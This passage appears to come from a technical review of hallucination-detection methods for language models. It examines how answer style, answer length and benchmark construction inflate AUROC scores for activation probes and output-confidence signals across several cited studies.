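A small neural network scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, at 0.925. Each dataset has 400 answers, a fifth of them used for testing, so a score near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. The reported score also comes from the best of 29 or 33 layers. Neither sampling error nor layer selection matters much compared with a gap of 0.4.

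Such a test can mislead because its right and wrong answers may differ in style. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on request, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that they tend to be longer than the right ones. Suppose 95% of the wrong answers are full sentences and 95% of the right ones are bare names. A detector that flags full sentences as wrong would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.95 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.95, but it would be useless on answers that one model wrote in one style. A probe can easily pick up length, punctuation and phrasing, because the vectors represent all of them.

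Another of Aiersilan's results points to style. On HaluEval-QA, the entropy of the last token's attention in the network's first block had an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 without any training. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first block does little more than compare individual tokens, so the answer's length or the identity of its last token seems at least as likely an explanation. The signal was much weaker on datasets without a passage. A classifier trained on the text of the answers would help decide between these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

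### Why sampling signals score 0.5

The sampling methods did badly for a reason unrelated to their quality. Self-consistency, as Aiersilan computed it, samples five fresh replies to the question and measures how much they agree. It doesn't use the supplied answer, so the right and wrong answers to a question get the same score, apart from random variation between samples.

The AUROC must then be 0.5. Let rᵢ be the score for both answers to question i. If rᵢ > rⱼ, the wrong answer to question i correctly outranks the right answer to question j, but the right answer to question i also outranks the wrong answer to question j. Each correctly ranked pair is therefore matched by an incorrectly ranked one, and the remaining pairs are ties. This holds even if the method can perfectly predict which questions the model gets wrong.

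Aiersilan acknowledges this and attributes the low scores to the test, not the methods. So the gap between 0.998 and 0.5 doesn't show that activations hold more evidence than the output. A fairer output signal would be the share of fresh samples that agree with the supplied answer, or the probability the model assigns to that answer, but the study includes neither.

Token probabilities depend on the supplied answer, but they can still mislead. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.49 for average token probability and 0.42 to 0.50 for P(True), compared with 0.98 for its own detector on both HaluEval and TriviaQA. That detector feeds summaries of the activations at 32 layers, plus some features of the next-token probabilities, to a transformer and then to six further classifiers.

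For TriviaQA, Alvi and colleagues took the right answers from the answer key and the wrong ones from Gemma-2-2B, a small model that often makes mistakes. A classifier could therefore get a near-perfect score just by distinguishing answer-key entries from Gemma's writing. The same difference could push the output signals' scores below 0.5. A model may give a low probability to a correct answer that is just a name, because it would have phrased the reply differently, and a high average probability to a fluent sentence that is false. In the study by Liu and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B wrote its own TriviaQA answers, and the best untrained output signal scored 0.773. In the study by Alvi and colleagues, the average probability scored 0.441 for the same model and questions from the same dataset.

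Alvi and colleagues take these results as proof that output confidence cannot detect deep factual errors. Their comparison includes a counterexample, a probability-based method that focuses on key tokens and scores 0.71 to 0.81. The comparison also reports an AUROC of 0.81 for EigenScore on TriviaQA, which is impossible on evenly paired answers if the samples depend only on the question. They may have computed the baselines differently, so the size of their detector's lead is uncertain.

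Style probably doesn't fully explain the high scores. Alvi and colleagues also translated the questions and answers into other languages with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On HaluEval, the detector's AUROC stayed at 0.96 in French but fell to 0.88–0.89 in Bangla and 0.76–0.79 in Amharic, a language in which both models are weak. The drop should have been smaller for a detector that relied only on the relative length of the answers, because translation mostly preserves relative length. The models' proficiency in the language evidently matters, though representing either style or facts requires that proficiency.

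### An audit of six datasets

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other models, to measure how much of the field's reported performance comes from answer text supplied in the prompt. The prompts in four of their six datasets contain such text.

Their text baseline computes the similarity between the right and wrong answers from word frequencies, without access to the model. They report AUROCs of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. These figures may be misleading because the published formula gives one similarity for each pair of answers rather than a score for each answer. If the method compares every answer with the reference, the right answer matches itself perfectly, so a high AUROC isn't evidence that right and wrong answers differ in style. A classifier trained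 on the answer texts alone would have been a better control.

The more convincing test reran one detector on answers that the model wrote itself. This detector is a logistic regression on the differences between the averaged vectors of four upper layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers and 0.62 on the generated ones. Even if the second test used only about 100 answers, half of them wrong, the standard error would be about 0.06, so the drop of 0.34 is too large to be chance. The score most likely fell because the detector had been detecting features of the supplied text.

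How the test is set up seems to matter at least as much as the detector. For versions of Azaria and Mitchell's method that read the last token at one layer, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.54 on HaluEval, Alvi and colleagues report 0.87 to 0.89, and Aiersilan reports at least 0.997. On TruthfulQA, the same type of probe on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.656 in one study and 0.914 in another. The HaluEval studies used different models and the TruthfulQA studies used different answer pairs, but the differences are so large that a score on either benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what text the model processed.

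Hussain and Kantarcioglu are too pessimistic about activation-based methods on RAGTruth, a collection of document-based responses. They report that no detector exceeds 0.57 and treat this as a limit of those methods, but Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.879 to 0.894 on the same dataset with ordinary logistic regression, and Singh and colleagues reached 0.814 to 0.837. The main difference may be the amount of training data, since Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 labelled responses and Hussain and Kantarcioglu used about 400.

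The audit is also inconsistent. Its results for RAGTruth include a detector with an AUROC of 0.78, well above the stated limit. On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as freely generated, their best probes average about 0.88 across the 12 models. The audit reports two different text baselines for HaluBench, 0.77 in the main results and about 0.50 in a diagram. If 0.77 is correct, style may explain much of that probe score too.

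They also combined four of their own scores in a logistic regression, which lowered AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.729 to 0.698 and raised it on HaluBench from 0.915 to 0.956. They conclude that the quality of the signals limits detection more than the method of combining them. But all four scores are derived from activations, and none is a direct output signal such as token probability, so the experiment doesn't test whether activations and output confidence complement each other.

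### Answer length as a detector

If the model writes all the answers itself, right and wrong answers no longer differ in author, but they can still differ in length. *The Illusion of Progress* tested answer length alone as a detector. On Mistral-7B's answers to Google search queries, length had an AUROC of 0.934 when the answers were labelled by word overlap, higher than any of the six established detectors. When a judge model labelled the answers, the AUROC was 0.634. The higher score is mostly due to the word-overlap rule, which penalises long answers whether or not they are true.

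The researchers confirmed this by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no facts. Four repetitions raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964. The paper's headline figure for perplexity is a 45.9% fall in AUROC under the judge's labels, but that is a percentage of the lower score. As a percentage of the original score, the fall is 31%.

Length still works fairly well as a detector, even with the judge's labels. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three question sets, with five worked examples in the prompt.

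| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |

For Mistral, the length of a single answer does as well as EigenScore, which is computed from the internal vectors of ten samples. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.89 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama, so it may largely be a compute-heavy way to measure length. For Llama, EigenScore does better than length, so it presumably contains some other information.

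Some of the length signal comes from refusals, which count as hallucinations in this study and tend to be longer than a one-word answer. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Google queries. But Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions, and length still had an AUROC of 0.729 there. So wrong answers themselves seem to be longer, perhaps because the model adds explanations to them. A detector can legitimately use that difference, but the signal may weaken if someone changes the prompt to ask for longer or shorter answers.

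*The Illusion of Progress* did not test trained probes, which can learn to use answer length whenever it predicts the label. A simple check is to compare answers of similar length, which lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.013 in the study by Rathmayr and colleagues. Kirin and Miglani and colleagues compared several answers by one model to the same question. This removes both the question shortcuts and the difference between authors, though answer length can still vary. The probe scores in those comparisons ranged from 0.53 to 0.84, well below the near-perfect results on supplied answers.
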